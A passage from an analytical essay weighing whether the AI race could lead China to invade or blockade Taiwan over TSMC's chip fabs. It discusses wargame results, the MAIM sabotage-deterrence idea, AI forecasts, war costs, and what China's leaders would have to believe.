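In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded to seize TSMC's fabs, which set American companies back significantly. China sometimes gained computing power by restarting the fabs, so these players had a reason to capture them as well as to cut off the supply of chips. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that Taiwan was usually "not determinative", because losing the chips slowed AI progress without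 stopping it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked near the end to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI.

The findings come from three facilitators, who had also helped design the game. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each reviewed notes on their own games and separately listed recurring patterns. The three then grouped the patterns in a session run by a fourth researcher, who had not facilitated any games.

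The "around a third" figure therefore relies partly on memory, and the paper does not give the number of recent games. If China invaded for chips in four of 12 games, chance alone would make that result compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 65 percent. Even a precise rate would not measure how likely China is to invade for chips in reality.

The main difficulty is that the game is built on much of what the argument is meant to prove. Its technology always leads towards AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, and most players arrive knowing this, so they begin with a high b in the formula. The people playing China's leaders are mostly Westerners, and they do not have to face bereaved families or a collapsing economy. Facilitators, not engineers, decide whether captured fabs will run. The games do show that informed people who accept the premise turn to Taiwan fairly often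 without being told to, but they cannot show whether Xi Jinping accepts it.

### Threatened sabotage and the fabs

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion of Taiwan would favour Chinese AI, but they think rival powers can restrain each other without a war over the island. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seemed close to building an AI that surpassed people at every strategically important task, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. Each government would expect this, so none would race ahead alone.

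In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless (he puts this at about 70 percent), China would have to respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold.

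His list of possible attacks ranges from hacking and assassinations to nuclear explosions high above the United States, but it doesn't include attacks on Taiwan's fabs. He mentions Taiwan only to point out that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun there. Such a war might raise his second figure to, say, 80 percent. But a country already at war would also be less willing to back down. If that lowered his third figure to 40 percent, the total would be 22 percent, slightly less than before.

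Taiwan's exposed fabs could make MAIM more stable in one way. They give China a way to slow American AI without attacking American territory, so Washington would have more reason to negotiate over the pace of development.

Taiwan's fabs seem more likely to upset deterrence under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) than to stabilise it. A threat of sabotage deters best when the sabotage would work quickly, affect only the dangerous project and still be possible next year. Stopping Taiwan's fabs would take many months to slow a project and would damage every economy that uses chips, including China's. The threat would also weaken as packaging plants opened in America, so China would have to act on it early or watch it fade, which makes it a poor deterrent. China could still sabotage American data centres after the fabs had moved, so MAIM does not need Taiwan to be vulnerable.

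Other writers prefer to lower the stakes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the race takes. For Taiwan, resilience would mean keeping packaging plants and spare parts in other countries, which would reduce r without directly threatening China.

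Assurance would change b and D by persuading Beijing that a stronger America would leave it alone. The "Intelligence Rising" facilitators came to think that an agreement protecting both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. Delaney doubts that Washington could make a binding promise, since nobody could enforce it once the United States had overwhelming power. As one remedy, he considers building American AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he thinks the United States may not want to limit itself that much.

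### Taiwan in AI forecasts

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes the cut-off motive. China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan because the United States has so much more computing power. In a later scenario in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, China blockades the island in 2034 after American cyberattacks on its AI development, so the sabotage that MAIM relies on leads to a crisis over Taiwan instead of preventing one.

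A reader's comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could roughly match the United States in computing power by cutting off Taiwan's chips. The estimates in the previous section do not support this for the first few years. Another comment warns that a world war would hold back AI in both countries by breaking up their trade, which seems more plausible.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could easily start for reasons other than AI before either government took powerful AI seriously, and objects that forecasters mostly imagine a war about AI. When the paper appeared, traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of an invasion at around 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Both figures are far above what most specialists expect, and the paper says the 2027 figure may be a bit high.

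Even a war that began over Taiwanese independence would stop the fabs, and leaders might come to see AI as decisive during it. China could also gain computing power if Washington relaxed its export controls as part of a peace deal. An American government that did not think AI decisive might consider this a minor concession.

### Cheaper ways to slow a rival

China would lose much more than chips in a war. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* expects each side to suffer tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and lose dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China would lose 11 percent of its output in the first year. That is about $2.2 trillion, more than 20 times what China has put into its chip industry since 2014. The comparison shows how highly China's leaders would have to value a delay to American AI, although money cannot buy them an EUV machine.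 If the cost of the war in the attack model were 80 instead of 45, attacking would make sense only if Beijing put the danger above 80 percent.

China also has less drastic options. Its hackers could steal American models or damage the software that trains them. Model theft was among the most common events in "Intelligence Rising". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick take China's limits on rare earth exports as a sign that it is more willing to escalate, though they think this leverage may shrink over time. There is also a precedent for physical attacks on data centres. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it was already at war.

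Suppose sabotage would cost China 2 units, including the risk of retaliation, and remove 15 percent of the danger, compared with 25 percent for war. When b is 10 percent, sabotage is worth +1 and war is worth 0. When b is 30 percent, sabotage is worth +7 and war +10. War is the better choice only when b is above 15 percent, so a moderately worried leader would send hackers, but a very worried one might still invade.

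Beijing might also gain control of the chips without interrupting their supply. Collins and Erickson describe a scenario in which Chinese military pressure cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing then privately offers the money to buy 51 percent of the company and promises to protect Taiwan's air and sea traffic if the sale goes through. In a scenario by the China scholar Eyck Freymann, quoted in Doomberg's *Flipping the Script*, China tightens its hold on the island step by step while AI chips keep flowing to America. Washington would then have to decide whether to risk that supply by escalating.

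A China in this position could ration America's chips, gaining much of the benefit of a cut-off while harming itself far less. This makes an invasion aimed mainly at American AI less likely. Taiwan would still be in danger, because the same motive would favour blockades and other pressure short of war.

### What would China's leaders have to believe?

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might tempt a government to fight over AGI. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders need to understand how much AI could change the world, but those most convinced of it may also be the most tempted to attack.

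China's leaders do not seem convinced yet, although outsiders know little about what they think. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China is concentrating on practical uses such as robotics, and suggest that Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is overblown. They also list more ordinary reasons for Xi to hold back, including a weak property market, youth unemployment and corruption scandals in the armed forces.

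RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AI might make the pressure to act early especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a specialist in war, expects AGI to give its owner military advantages but says he cannot judge how likely it is to arrive soon.

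For the cut-off motive to lead to war, Beijing would have to believe that AI will soon decide which country is stronger, and that China cannot keep up by building or stealing it. It would also have to believe that stopping the fabs would delay the Americans long enough to matter, that sabotage and pressure would not be enough, and that it could survive the resulting war. Current evidence is weakest on the length of the delay and the inadequacy of sabotage and pressure, and doubts about these would hold back even a leader who was sure that AI was decisive.

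Chinese leaders' opinions about AI itself could change quickest, and events in America would strongly influence them. Export controls, fast progress in American laboratories and officials' talk of a race for supremacy all give Beijing reason to think that Washington believes winning would bring real advantages. China's leaders might become alarmed simply because they concluded that the United States was acting on the most extravagant hopes for AI, even if they did not share those hopes.
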